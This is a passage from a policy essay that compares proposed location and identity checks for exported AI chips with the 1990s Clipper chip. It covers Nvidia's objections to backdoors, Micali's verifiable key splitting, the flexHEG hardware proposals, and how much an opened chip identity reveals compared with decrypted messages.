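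CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) reached a more guarded conclusion. It found that timed location checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but that they had serious shortcomings that had received too little attention. It examined five kinds of method, and only timed checks and physical inspections met its standards for accuracy, security, verifiability and repeatability. In its simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks.

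### The reply to "Clipper Chip 2.0"

Opponents of the Act call it a second Clipper chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* answers with three differences.

The most important difference is that Clipper was designed to let investigators hear private conversations, while a timed location check would show only that a chip is within about 50 miles of where it should be, not which model it is training or on what data. The check would not disable a chip that had been moved. The Action Fund adds that operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature, and that power use can reveal a company's training schedule, which is arguably more sensitive than the region its data centre is in.

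Clipper required new hardware, whereas a software update could add location checks to existing AI chips, largely because their makers have already built identity keys into them. This difference addresses objections about cost and delay more than objections about government power, since a government can also require software.

The Action Fund also contrasts Clipper's secret cipher with a transparent process that companies would run. Companies would receive the location data, with no live feed to any agency, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

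In its reply, the Action Fund states that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but under the clause it quotes, Commerce merely doesn't have to require them. Company custody is also just one way to run the system. It doesn't legally limit what the government may hold, because Commerce could keep its own register of chips.

Company custody also has a practical weakness. The Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". If he is right, they are poor choices to hold the evidence and decide when to report it. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after resale, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. That would probably catch more smugglers, but it would also create the kind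 of central record that the Action Fund tells readers they need not fear.

### Extending the argument to hidden identities

The Action Fund argues for location checks and does not propose an openable identity. Denning suggested a similar idea in 1996, that escrow could control anonymity as well as secrecy. Users of digital cash, or of remailers that strip the sender's name from an email, would stay anonymous unless a court order or other legal authority allowed someone to trace them. She cited an electronic cash design by Ernie Brickell, Peter Gemmell and David Kravitz that let trustees trace otherwise anonymous payments.

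Applying this argument to AI chips is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Anyone who can read or steal a standing register can learn where every chip is and who has it. With openable identities, the authority that opens them can identify one suspicious chip without exposing the rest of the owner's stock, and can leave a record of each opening for auditors. Nobody would need to keep records of every chip's movements beyond the original sales records.

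However, anonymity would make some smuggling harder to spot. Suppose a data centre buys 1,000 chips and secretly sends 50 to China. If each chip identifies itself when it answers a location check, the inspector gets only 950 answers and knows which chips are missing. If the answers are anonymous, the remaining 950 chips can produce 1,000 valid ones, and the inspector can't tell that some chips answered twice. Opening every signature would reveal the repeated answers, but that would be a full inventory, and signatures would no longer be opened only for cause. A workable design would need to detect repeated answers within one round of checks while keeping separate rounds unlinkable.

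### Which arguments are new

Unlike Clipper's defenders, supporters of access to chip identities can argue that their mechanism reads no data. This difference matters, and it fits Denning's own scheme, in which authentication needed no safeguard because it posed no threat to the police. But she was considering investigators' interests, and a chip's owner may have reasons to keep its identity private that she had no cause to consider. The evidence of need is also better than it was for Clipper. Denning predicted that investigators would lose access, then found that most were still managing, while prosecutors and journalists have already documented chip smuggling, though its total is uncertain.

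Other arguments resemble those that officials and Denning made for Clipper. Denning expected escrow to help American companies sell strong encryption abroad because the government would relax export limits on escrowed products. The Action Fund likewise argues that location checks would let the US government approve more chip sales, since without them it must either restrict exports broadly or tolerate smuggling. Both arguments depend on foreign customers accepting products with built-in American oversight.

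The assurances about custody also resemble those made for Clipper. They matter less for a plain location check than they did for Clipper, because a leak would not expose anyone's conversations. They matter a great deal for an identity that can be opened, because its protection, like Clipper's, depends on the holders of secret keys using them only when the rules allow.

The Act is harder to defend as voluntary than Clipper was. Officials could tell anyone who distrusted Clipper not to buy it. The Act would impose a check on every covered chip exported, and a foreign customer could refuse only by buying a different product. But making the check compulsory helps answer the old objection that criminals would opt out. A drug dealer who used PGP instead of Clipper did nothing that would alert an escrow agent, whereas a chip that fails to respond to a required location check gives investigators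 a reason to ask where it went.

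## The case against any government opening in a chip

Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer the Clipper comparison by pointing out that a location check reveals little. Opponents still object to any government opening in a chip, meaning any function that lets a government read, disable, locate or identify the chip without its owner's consent. They cite Clipper as the example of what goes wrong.

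### Nvidia's statement

The best-known version of this argument is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which the company's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025. Reber began by noting that people use GPUs in hospital scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and data centres. Someone who could disable these chips remotely could do serious harm, and he called a built-in way to disable them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

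Reber's main technical objection was that such a control creates a single point of failure. Security engineers normally protect a system in layers, so that an attacker who gets past one safeguard still faces others. A command that overrides the owner has to pass through every layer by design, so an attacker who learns to issue it doesn't need to defeat any of them. Reber also objected that a control wired into a chip is permanent and outside the owner's control. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He thought customers lose confidence in a product once they know an opening exists, even if nobody has misused it.

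Reber wrote that Clipper "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors". He said that researchers found fundamental flaws, the escrow system created central points for adversaries to attack, and users stopped trusting the product. He misdescribed the 1994 flaw, which let users shut investigators out rather than letting intruders in, but he was right that the escrow agents' stores of keys were central targets.

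Another of Reber's comparisons is weaker. He praised governments and companies for uniting to eliminate the risk from Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that became public in 2018, instead of exploiting them. Manufacturers did much of that work with software and firmware updates that somewhat slowed processors they had already sold. Updates may therefore remove the danger from a flaw in silicon even though the flaw itself is permanent.

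Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. The week before, Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over possible tracking functions in the H20, which it was about to resume selling in China, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia had said that the halt in H20 sales lowered its revenue forecast by about $8 billion. It published Reber's post in English and Chinese, so he was reassuring Beijing that the chips had no hidden controls while urging Washington not to require any. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund complains that Nvidia "will say anything to keep selling chips". Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false. Reber also had relevant experience from more than ten years in technology and security leadership for the US government, according to Nvidia's *Posts by David Reber Jr*.

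### Optional software that became compulsory

Some people defend a GPU kill switch by comparing it to the features that let people find or wipe their phones remotely. Reber rejected the comparison because those features are optional and the phone's owner controls them. He wrote that Nvidia supported open software that monitors and repairs GPUs with the user's knowledge and consent.

In December 2025 Nvidia described a product of this kind. Data-centre operators could choose to install a program that sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to a portal that Nvidia hosts. The program could not change a chip's settings, and Nvidia planned to publish the source code so that customers could inspect it.

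Within a year, some customers no longer had a choice. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds must use Fleet Intelligence, which appears to be the service it had described in 2025. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It assesses location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The day after the announcement, House lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, as Mollman describes, so the company had reason to look cooperative.

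Nvidia can still fairly distinguish this tool from a hardware backdoor, because a customer can see the software and remove it, though a neocloud that did so would break Nvidia's terms. But Reber's argument also relied on the user's consent, and a company that must install the tool to keep its supplier has not consented in the way a phone's owner does. Nvidia's programme now resembles the Act's location check in that respect.

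### Clipper as an argument against the Act

Reber mentioned neither the Chip Security Act nor location checks. Luke O'Grady applied the Clipper precedent to the bill in a 2025 article for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group with a long record of opposing encryption backdoors. He argued that manufacturers would sell the same chips to American and allied customers, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might learn where governments and armed forces keep their computers, and might even use the mechanism to disable them. Old chips would keep any such weakness even after Congress or Commerce changed the rules. O'Grady then cited Clipper as an example. He wrote that officials had repeatedly called it secure until a researcher found a design flaw, and that only one commercial telephone ever used it. He made the same mistake as Reber about what the flaw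 allowed.

Another objection would have applied even to a flawless Clipper chip. If criminals avoided it, only law-abiding users would risk having their keys stolen or misused. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Joseph Hoefer (2025), who works in government relations, made a similar case about AI chips. He wrote that smuggling networks already know how to hide a chip's final user behind resellers and complicated financing. He argued that honest companies would pay for unproven tracking systems, struggle with unclear rules and report false alarms, and he called the result "regulatory theater". He preferred closer vetting of customers, tighter oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud services.

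Hoefer and O'Grady both gave the example of a server in Singapore. It might be running an American company's regional cloud service, or a firm with Chinese connections might be using it to train a model. A location check would return the same result in both cases.

Not all the bill's critics work in or near industry. Shao (2026) criticises it in *Chip Wall*, a note in a New York University law journal, but allows that its sponsors may mean well.

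### The argument in steps

No single opponent makes the whole case, but their arguments fit together like this:

1. An opening made for a government will also work for anyone who steals the keys to it or finds a flaw in it.
2. Many chips share the same opening, so a single theft or flaw can affect all of them.
3. The owner can't remove the opening, and the manufacturer may be unable to repair it.
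4. Someone who misuses it can do severe harm, such as reading private data or stopping a hospital's machines.
5. A government that has an opening for one purpose will find other uses for it.
6. Smugglers and criminals will evade it, so honest owners will bear most of the risk for little public benefit.
7. Customers who know about the opening will trust the product less.

Therefore, governments should not require any opening in a chip, even one that reveals only which chip it is.

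Some of these premises apply to every kind of access, and others depend on what the government can do with it:

| Premise | Decryption or remote shutdown | Identity or location |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Others could use it | Yes | Yes |
| 2. One failure affects many chips | Yes | Yes, if one key or register covers them all |
| 3. The owner can't remove it | Yes | Yes for a built-in check, no for an on-site audit |
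| 4. Misuse does severe harm | Yes | Not directly, though a leak could expose sensitive sites |
| 5. Its uses will widen | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The guilty evade it | Yes, especially if it is voluntary | Less so if investigators notice missing chips |
| 7. Customers lose trust | Yes | Yes, though perhaps less |

The other risks are so alarming because the harm could be severe, but an identity check can't cause severe harm directly. The case against identity checks therefore depends heavily on the claim that their uses will widen. Without that claim, opponents can still object that thieves might learn where chips are and who owns them, but that is a much smaller danger than the one Reber described.

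Supporters can answer each point, first by arguing that a location check gives attackers little new because it would use identity keys already in the chips. Representative Bill Foster told Reuters in 2025 that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Designers can limit the damage from one failure by giving each chip its own key and dividing the power to reveal identities among several bodies. The check has to be outside the owner's control because some owners are smugglers, who would switch off an optional check. Where a built-in check would be too risky, such as at a site with no internet connection, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to on-site audits, which add nothing to the chip.

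Supporters can answer the claim of severe harm by saying that nobody can stop a hospital scanner by learning its serial number. The June 2026 text of the Act also covers only chips for data centres abroad, so it would exclude most of the machines on Reber's list. That limit weakens O'Grady's warning about American government computers, but not his warning about those of allied governments.

A compulsory check makes evasion harder, because a chip that doesn't respond raises suspicion. But it wouldn't catch a forbidden customer using the server in Singapore over the internet, because the chip stays where it is allowed to be. The Commerce Department now has separate rules for remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide.

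The evidence about trust from August 2025 helps both sides. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia when no law required tracking, so suspicion alone was enough to damage confidence, as Reber would expect. But Nvidia came under suspicion without a required mechanism, and supporters can argue that buyers could check a published one more easily than a company's denial.

### How an identity check could become something more

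The bill's history gives some support to the worry about widening use. Foster told Reuters he wanted rules both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from booting up. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the May 2025 bill would have had Commerce study stronger mechanisms and then carry out annual assessments for three years, and its report to Congress could have included a classified annex. The committee version also includes an assessment of "what enhancements, if any," the mechanisms should have in future, according to a supporter's summary, FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026). However, the June 2026 text dropped the study of ways to disable smuggled chips.

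Whether a later government could turn an identity check into something stronger also depends on the chip. A private key that signs replies can't read a customer's data or stop a processor. For a check to acquire those powers, three things would have to be true:

- **The manufacturer can change the chip's firmware after sale.** Firmware is the built-in software that controls the hardware. Chips of this kind typically accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a government would need to compel the manufacturer to sign a new version, or obtain its signing key.
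- **The firmware can reach the right parts of the chip.** To disable a chip, it must control something essential, such as the power or the clock that paces the calculations. To read data, it must have access to the memory that holds the data and a way to send it out.
- **The new firmware gets onto the chip.** An owner can refuse an update, unless the manufacturer makes it a condition of something the owner needs.

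A chip that needed regular permission to run would be easier to control. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a January 2024 proposal from the research organisation RAND for chips that perform a limited amount of processing under each licence. An official could stop such a chip by declining to renew its licence, without sending it a command.

Supporters say a firmware update could add location checks to chips already in use. If so, manufacturers can change what those chips do after sale, and the first condition holds. Firmware in modern GPUs also commonly manages power and clock speeds, so a shutdown function looks feasible. Reading data would be harder, because the firmware would have to send it out through a network the owner controls.

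But none of these conditions depends on an identity check. A government that could force Nvidia to issue firmware with a shutdown function could do so even if no chip had ever reported its location. With the check, officials would also know which chips to target, so they could order a shutdown of only the smuggled ones. That would be more useful than a general shutdown and easier to defend in public.

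They could also put a known identity to new uses without changing the chip. A law might require manufacturers to refuse updates to listed chips, or require software companies to block their programs from running on them. A purpose can change quickly. Nvidia promoted its monitoring service in December 2025 as a way to keep data centres running, and by the following November was requiring it for export-control audits.

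Engineers could prevent some of this by putting the identity function in a separate circuit that can only sign replies and has no connection to the chip's memory or power controls. No firmware update could give that circuit new powers, although the rest of the chip's firmware might still change. The circuit would require new hardware, so supporters could no longer cheaply update existing chips instead. It would also be as permanent as the controls Reber objected to, so the manufacturer could not repair flaws found later.

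## The case for an open design with shared custody

The owner of a chip with a separate signing circuit would need a reason to believe that the circuit can only sign. Clipper's users had to trust the government about what their chips could do, and people who hold a third view of the precedent think that was the real mistake. They argue that Clipper failed because it was secret, rushed and controlled by one government, so a public design under wider control could succeed. The cryptography behind this argument dates from 1992, and much of the rest comes from AI hardware proposals that researchers published in 2025.

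One government controlled Clipper and kept its design secret, and there are signs that it also rushed the project. Officers began programming chips in October 1993, only months after the outside panel had found the escrow arrangements too unfinished to evaluate. A slower, more open project might have sold more telephones, though these facts don't show that it would have.

### Shares that trustees can check

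Almost a year before the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, Silvio Micali, a computer scientist at MIT, had worked out an alternative. His *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1993) explained how to split a key so that each holder can check its own share without seeing the others. He had applied for a patent on the idea on 20 April 1992.

In a "fair" cryptosystem, each user chooses a private key and a matching public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to that user. The user splits the private key into shares held by several trustees. Micali suggested that the trustees be federal judges, or a mix that might include Congress and a civil rights group. A public directory lists the user's public key only after every trustee has approved it. If a court orders a wiretap, the trustees hand over their shares and the government rebuilds the private key.

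Splitting the key would not be enough, because a criminal could give the trustees meaningless numbers and nobody would find out until the police needed the key. Micali's solution uses a calculation that raises a base number to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Anyone who knows the power can easily calculate the remainder, but ordinary computers have no known efficient way to work back from the remainder to the power.

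Suppose the prime is 23, the base is 5 and there are two trustees. The user picks the shares 3 and 9, which add up to a private key of 12:

```
First share       3     public piece   5^3  leaves remainder 10
Second share      9     public piece   5^9  leaves remainder 11
Private key      12     public key     5^12 leaves remainder 18
```

The trustees and the directory's managers then check the shares:

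1. The user gives the first trustee 3 and 10, and the second trustee 9 and 11.
2. The first trustee raises 5 to the power 3, gets a remainder of 10 and signs the number 10. The second trustee does the same with 9 and signs 11.
3. The managers multiply the two signed numbers. The product is 110, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23. This matches the public key, so they list it.

The check works because multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents, so 5^3 × 5^9 = 5^12. Neither trustee sees the other's share, and the managers see neither share, but all of them can be sure that the shares add up to the right key. If the user had given the second trustee 8 instead of 9, the trustee would have got 16 rather than 11 and refused to sign. If the user had also changed the public piece to 16, the managers would have got 22 rather than 18 and rejected the key. Anyone could find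 the shares in this small example by trying all 22 powers, so a real system would use a prime hundreds of digits long.

Clipper's users could not make such checks because they never saw their chips' unit keys. Micali objected that the factory "single-handedly knows" each chip's secret, which defeats the purpose of having two escrow agents. In his system, the user makes the key and its shares, and so knows that nobody else can have the whole key unless all the trustees combine their shares.

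Micali's method, unlike Skipjack, could also be public. Its safeguard is that the directory lists only keys the trustees have approved, so publishing the method does no harm. Criminals could still use another system, but Micali argued that they would lose the convenience of looking up each other's keys.

He also tried to limit what investigators could do with a key once they had it. Users could have a separate key for each month, so an order covering March would not expose messages from April, whereas a Clipper chip kept one unit key for life. A judge could also disguise a request so that the trustees would not know whose share they were releasing and could not warn the suspect. However, this would also prevent the trustees from objecting to the choice of target.

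Kilian and Leighton (1994), in *Failsafe Key Escrow*, reported that the US government had acquired a licence to Micali's technology. They also found a serious weakness in it. Because users chose their own keys, criminals could choose keys that let them communicate beyond the trustees' reach while still passing every check. Kilian and Leighton proposed that the user and the authorities choose each key together, so that neither controls the result.

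An openable chip identity would need a different arrangement, because a group signature scheme usually has one opening key for all the chips. The trustees could create that key jointly with the same arithmetic. One would choose 3 in private and publish 10, and the other would choose 9 and publish 11. Anyone could then multiply the published numbers to get the public key, 18. Nobody would hold the private key, 12, whereas Clipper's workstation briefly held every unit key it made. Each trustee would also have to prove that it knew its own secret number. Otherwise the last trustee to publish could choose a number that cancelled out the others and gave it sole control of the key. Chip owners could check all of this from published data, but they and the trustees would need a separate proof that any given signature can be opened.

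### The flexHEG proposals

The most detailed recent plan for AI hardware that rival governments could all trust is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned three reports on it, dated April 2025. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and the outside world, inside a sealed enclosure. The processor checks what the chip is doing and signs statements about it. A company could prove, for example, that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. If someone tries to break into the enclosure, it erases the signing key.

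The design would be open source and open to audit, and the enclosure would have to withstand tampering even by a government. In *flexHEG* (2025), David Dalrymple, who originated the concept, also wanted the hardware to keep its owner's trust and have no channel for covert surveillance, a condition that directly addresses the fear of backdoors.

The chip's owner alone, a group of states, or anyone in between could set the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a version in which several major states share control. The factory puts each state's public key into the guarantee processor, which then accepts new rules only if all of those states have signed them. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, so nobody can keep running an old one.

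Expiry creates a new danger, because a single state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. But with only three states or blocs, any two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

FlexHEG would do far more than identify chips. Its processor could see data going in and out, and in some versions it could stop the chip from working. Aarne and Petrie accept that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". They argue that requiring several states to agree would make abuse harder, and that a version limited to verification would leave owners free to refuse a request. But they also expect such a system to rely on outside punishment for those who refuse, so owners might have little real freedom to do so.

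Under the plan, inspectors would need to know who owns each chip, so Aarne and Petrie propose an international registry instead of hidden identities that trustees could open. A system meant only to trace smuggled chips could use flexHEG's open design and shared control without its power over what chips compute.

### What exists in December 2026

Parts of such a system are already available. Nvidia sells chips that can attest to their own configuration, and the open-source projects OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the small security modules that protect a device's keys. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. They also found four products on sale with the top rating under the US government's standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic devices. An enclosure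 for an AI chip would have to be just as secure while letting out up to 1,200 watts of heat. They judge that even the best existing enclosures would probably not stop a government.

The complete system remains a proposal. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most ways of verifying such agreements needed years of research. However, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still listed attestation that resists a government with physical access to the chip as needing research and development, but described the gap as narrowing.

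Building the system into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimated that the new chips would displace the old ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. A manufacturer starting now would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034.

Openable identities for AI chips are at an even earlier stage. Cryptographers continue to develop group signatures with an opening function, and *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) applies one to guests in smart environments. Nobody appears to have published a worked-out scheme of this kind for AI chips.

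If haste contributed to Clipper's failure, the flexHEG timetable is also a concern. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a surge in data-centre construction, and the companion report on international uses predicts that the first versions will be "improvised solutions". A hurried first version could damage trust in later ones.

### Does the chip match the design?

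Buyers can learn from a published design what the factory should have made. The factory could still add something, and the owner of a sealed chip cannot easily find out. Frankel and Yung raised this problem about Clipper in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995). It was worse for Clipper because users could not know what a correct chip would contain. They suggested that independent auditors could give some assurance.

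The flexHEG reports propose scanning randomly chosen finished chips in detail and comparing the scans with the published design. Aarne and Petrie give the example of testing one chip in every thousand. At that rate, the chance of testing at least one altered chip would be about 63 per cent if a factory had altered 1,000 chips (1 − 0.999^1000), over 99 per cent if it had altered 5,000, and under 10 per cent if it had altered 100.

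Sampling is therefore good at catching changes to a whole production run but likely to miss a few altered chips, which might be all a spy needs to follow one company. Aarne and Petrie would make such spying harder by assigning chips to customers at random, so that nobody could steer the altered chips to a chosen buyer.

Alternatively, two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would contain both and lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one would not be enough. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra hardware might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. Group signatures would complicate the comparison because they normally include fresh random numbers. Even two processors without backdoors would produce different signatures unless they first agreed on the numbers.

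The published design might contain a subtle flaw that reviewers miss. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, DES and a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, although both methods were public. They recommend that experts from countries that distrust each other design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice. This process is slow, which makes the 2027 target harder to meet.

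### Who would hold the shares

Splitting a key helps only if the holders are independent and enough of them remain willing to act. The arrangements that Clipper and Micali offered compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Fewest holders who could open a key improperly | Fewest who could block a proper opening |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper's two agents | Two, both under one President | One |
| Micali: all five trustees | Five | One |
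| Micali: any three of five | Three | Three |
| Micali: five groups of three, with copies of one share in each group | Five, one from each group | Three, all from one group |

Suppose each holder has a one-in-ten chance of giving in to improper pressure, and the holders are independent. The chance that both of two holders give in is 1 per cent, and the chance that all five of five do is 1 in 100,000. If any three of the five are enough to recover the key, the chance is about 0.9 per cent, hardly better than with two. But if one official can give orders to all the holders, the key's safety depends on that official's honesty, however many holders there are.

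The President could have ordered Clipper's escrow agents to release their shares of the keys. Adding a court and a body answering to Congress as key holders would have fixed much of this problem for Americans, because the President could not simply have ordered those two to release their shares. It would have done little for foreigners, since all the holders would still have been American institutions under American law.

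Sharing custody across several countries would put the holders beyond the reach of any one government, but the choice of countries matters. A Chinese buyer might reasonably regard the United States and its close intelligence partners as a single holder. Frankel and Yung thought that international escrow might need agents whom all the countries could trust, even if they distrusted each other. Aarne and Petrie point out that if two rival blocs check each other, countries outside both can rely on the result unless the blocs collude.

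Including a rival would make the holders more independent, but it could let the rival block the tracing of smuggled chips. If China held one share and every holder had to agree, China could refuse to open the identity of a chip that a Chinese company had smuggled in. Requiring only three of five holders to agree would remove that veto. But Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over changes to flexHEG's rules, for fear that the others would combine against them. Those states would have the same reason to want a veto over opening chip identities. An arrangement without China would be more useful for enforcing American export controls, but Chinese buyers would have less reason to trust it.

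## Whether revealing a chip's identity is safer than revealing messages

Dividing the key that unlocks a chip's serial number among rival governments would take a lot of work. Whether that work is justified depends on how much harm someone could do by learning which chip is which. Supporters of location checks say that person still couldn't read any data. Clipper's design reflected a similar judgement, because it protected a telephone's identity much less carefully than the conversation on it.

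### The serial number had one lock

Investigators removed the access field's two layers of encryption in turn:

```
Sent with the call              E_F( E_U(S), N, C )
After decrypting with F         E_U(S), N, C
After decrypting with U         S, N, C
```

Investigators could read the serial number N with the family key F alone, but they also needed the unit key U to decrypt the session key S.

Denning and Smid describe how representatives of the two family key agents loaded the family key into the decrypt processor in advance. The processor could then display both telephones' serial numbers before investigators contacted the escrow agents. Officials stressed the escrow agents more than any other safeguard, but the agents did not prevent investigators from learning which devices were in use on a call.

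Investigators were still supposed to have a wiretap order first, and the decrypt processor sat in a secured room and needed a physical key to start. But these controls would have become harder to maintain as the system grew. Matt Blaze and three colleagues took notes when NSA and FBI officials visited Bell Labs, and PRIVACY Forum (1994) published the notes. The officials said that there was only one family key so far, and that the FBI would have the decoding machine at first, but any agency with the power to wiretap might eventually be able to buy one. Each machine would have needed the same family key.

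The designers regarded the link between a chip's serial number and a person as sensitive. A member of the Skipjack review panel told Blaze's group that this was why the escrow agents would not see the wiretap order. Without the order, the agents could not tell whose telephone a serial number belonged to.

### Early warnings about traffic analysis

Critics noticed the weaker protection in April 1993, the month Clipper was announced. In *The Family Key*, posted to the cypherpunks mailing list, a cryptography and privacy forum, Shapiro (1993) suggested that Clipper's largest weakness might be its exposure to traffic analysis, though he said he wasn't sure. Traffic analysis means studying who communicates with whom, when and how often, without reading what they say. Shapiro assumed the NSA would know the family key and could use it to follow every Clipper device, and he thought watching traffic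 often revealed more about a person than listening did. He also reported Denning's answer that investigators would get a wiretap order before decrypting the serial number.

In *Hellman's Hints*, another contributor, who signed as Bill (1993), explained how the serial number would help an eavesdropper. Long-distance networks carried conversations on one set of lines and the signals that routed them on another, so an eavesdropper had to record both and match them up. With Clipper, recording the conversation lines would be enough, because every call carried its chip's serial number. Bill also expected the family key to leak, because every chip contained it and hundreds of people would probably have access to it.

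He wondered whether an eavesdropper without the family key might still recognise a device by looking for the same encrypted label on different calls. This worry seems to have been unfounded. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls experiments on a related chip in which the whole access field changed whenever the chip generated a new starting value, which left no fixed pattern to look for without the family key.

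Shapiro's assumption about the NSA is harder to check. In the published procedure, two family key agents held the components of the family key, and the NSA is mentioned only as the system's developer. When Blaze's group asked whether intelligence agencies would get keys through the same escrow arrangements as the police, the NSA did not answer.

Records of who calls whom were useful to investigators. According to officials' figures in Blaze's notes, there were 919 authorised wiretaps in 1992 and 10,000 pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials. That is about eleven pen registers for every wiretap. Pen registers were easier to use under American law because they needed only a routine court order. An investigator with such an order could get the same information from the telephone company, so the family key would have been most valuable to someone who wanted to collect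 it without asking anyone.

The serial number could also point to the wrong person. Frankel and Yung showed that a criminal could attach an innocent user's access field to a different message. Investigators would then ask for the innocent user's key and could decrypt that person's calls. Frankel and Yung also warned that a suspect could use a false serial number as an alibi.

Ordinary attestations protect a chip's identity less well than Clipper did, because anyone can link one chip's signatures without a secret key. Group signatures would protect it better than Clipper did. Clipper encrypted and decrypted the serial number with the same secret key, so every chip had to contain that key. With group signatures, each chip needs only public information to hide its identity, and the authority can keep the key that reveals it. Taking a chip apart would therefore not let anyone identify other chips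 from their signatures. A signature also depends on the chip's own private key, so nobody could simply copy it onto another message the way Frankel and Yung copied Clipper's access field.

### What an opened identity adds to other records

Supporters are right that a single location check wouldn't reveal how a chip is being used. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that a timed check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip".

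An opened identity reveals more when combined with other records. The manufacturer's sales records would show who first bought the chip, though this might be a reseller. A location check would add a rough area, which effectively identifies the site if the area has only one large data centre. The date of the signature shows that the chip was in use by then. If the authority opens signatures from many chips at the same site, it can also estimate the number of chips there and track its growth.

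It could estimate the number of chips at a site without opening a signature from every one. Suppose it opens signatures from 200 different chips, chosen at random, and does the same a week later. If 20 chips appear in both samples, a tenth of the second sample was also in the first. This suggests that the first 200 chips were about a tenth of the total, which would be 2,000. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate could easily be wrong by several hundred, but it would distinguish a small commercial site from one that could train a leading model.

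Competitors may be able to infer a company's plans from the size of its new cluster, and an armed force may need to keep a cluster's very existence secret. If a defence ministry buys chips through a civilian contractor, encrypting its data does not hide whether it has 2,000 advanced chips at a certain base.

### One message under both systems

To compare the harms, imagine a company in Malaysia that rents out AI chips. Its site manager sends head office a message saying that the site has assigned 2,000 chips to a drug maker for six weeks from 1 March, at $3 per chip per hour.

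In the first case, the manager sends the message through a device with escrowed keys, as in Clipper. In the second, the manager uses ordinary encryption without escrow, but the chips have openable identities and sign a daily location check. In both cases, an outsider has recorded the traffic and obtained the keys shown in the table. In the second case, the outsider also has the manufacturer's sales records.

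| Fact in the message | Family key | Family and unit keys | One opened chip signature | Many opened chip signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Only if the device's owner is known | Yes | Yes, if it was the first buyer | Yes, if it was the first buyer |
| The site | No | Yes | Roughly | Roughly |
| The number of chips | No | Yes | No | An estimate |
| The dates of the job | No | Yes | No | Only if chips also sign when a job starts |
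| The customer | No | Yes | No | No |
| The price | No | Yes | No | No |

Clipper's escrowed unit key exposes the full contents of every recorded message the device has sent. Opening a chip's signatures never reveals the customer, the price or the model. Whether they reveal dates depends on how the operator uses attestation. If the chips sign an attestation for each new customer, the signatures would show roughly when jobs begin.

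Partial information can still be valuable. If the outsider learned that about 2,000 chips were busy for six weeks (1,008 hours), and knew that the usual rental price was about $3 per chip-hour, they could calculate that the job took about 2 million chip-hours and was worth about $6 million.

A group's opening key would also cover more than a Clipper unit key, which opened only one device's messages. It could identify the chip behind any signature from the group, including old signatures that somebody had saved. Each identification would do less harm than a decrypted message, but one stolen key could lead to far more of them. The opening key is therefore more like Clipper's family key than like the unit keys that the two escrow agents guarded.

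Shapiro's claim that traffic can be more revealing than content applies less well to AI chips than to telephones. A Clipper call carried a serial number from each phone, so someone collecting them could work out who knew whom. A location check takes place between a chip and a server whose purpose is publicly known. The check reveals that the chip exists and roughly where it is, but nothing about its owner's business relationships.

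### The Pentium III serial number

In 1999, people objected strongly to the serial number in Intel's new processor for personal computers, the Pentium III, even though the number could not decrypt anything. Intel programmed the 96-bit number into the chip at the factory, and any program on the computer could read it with a single instruction.

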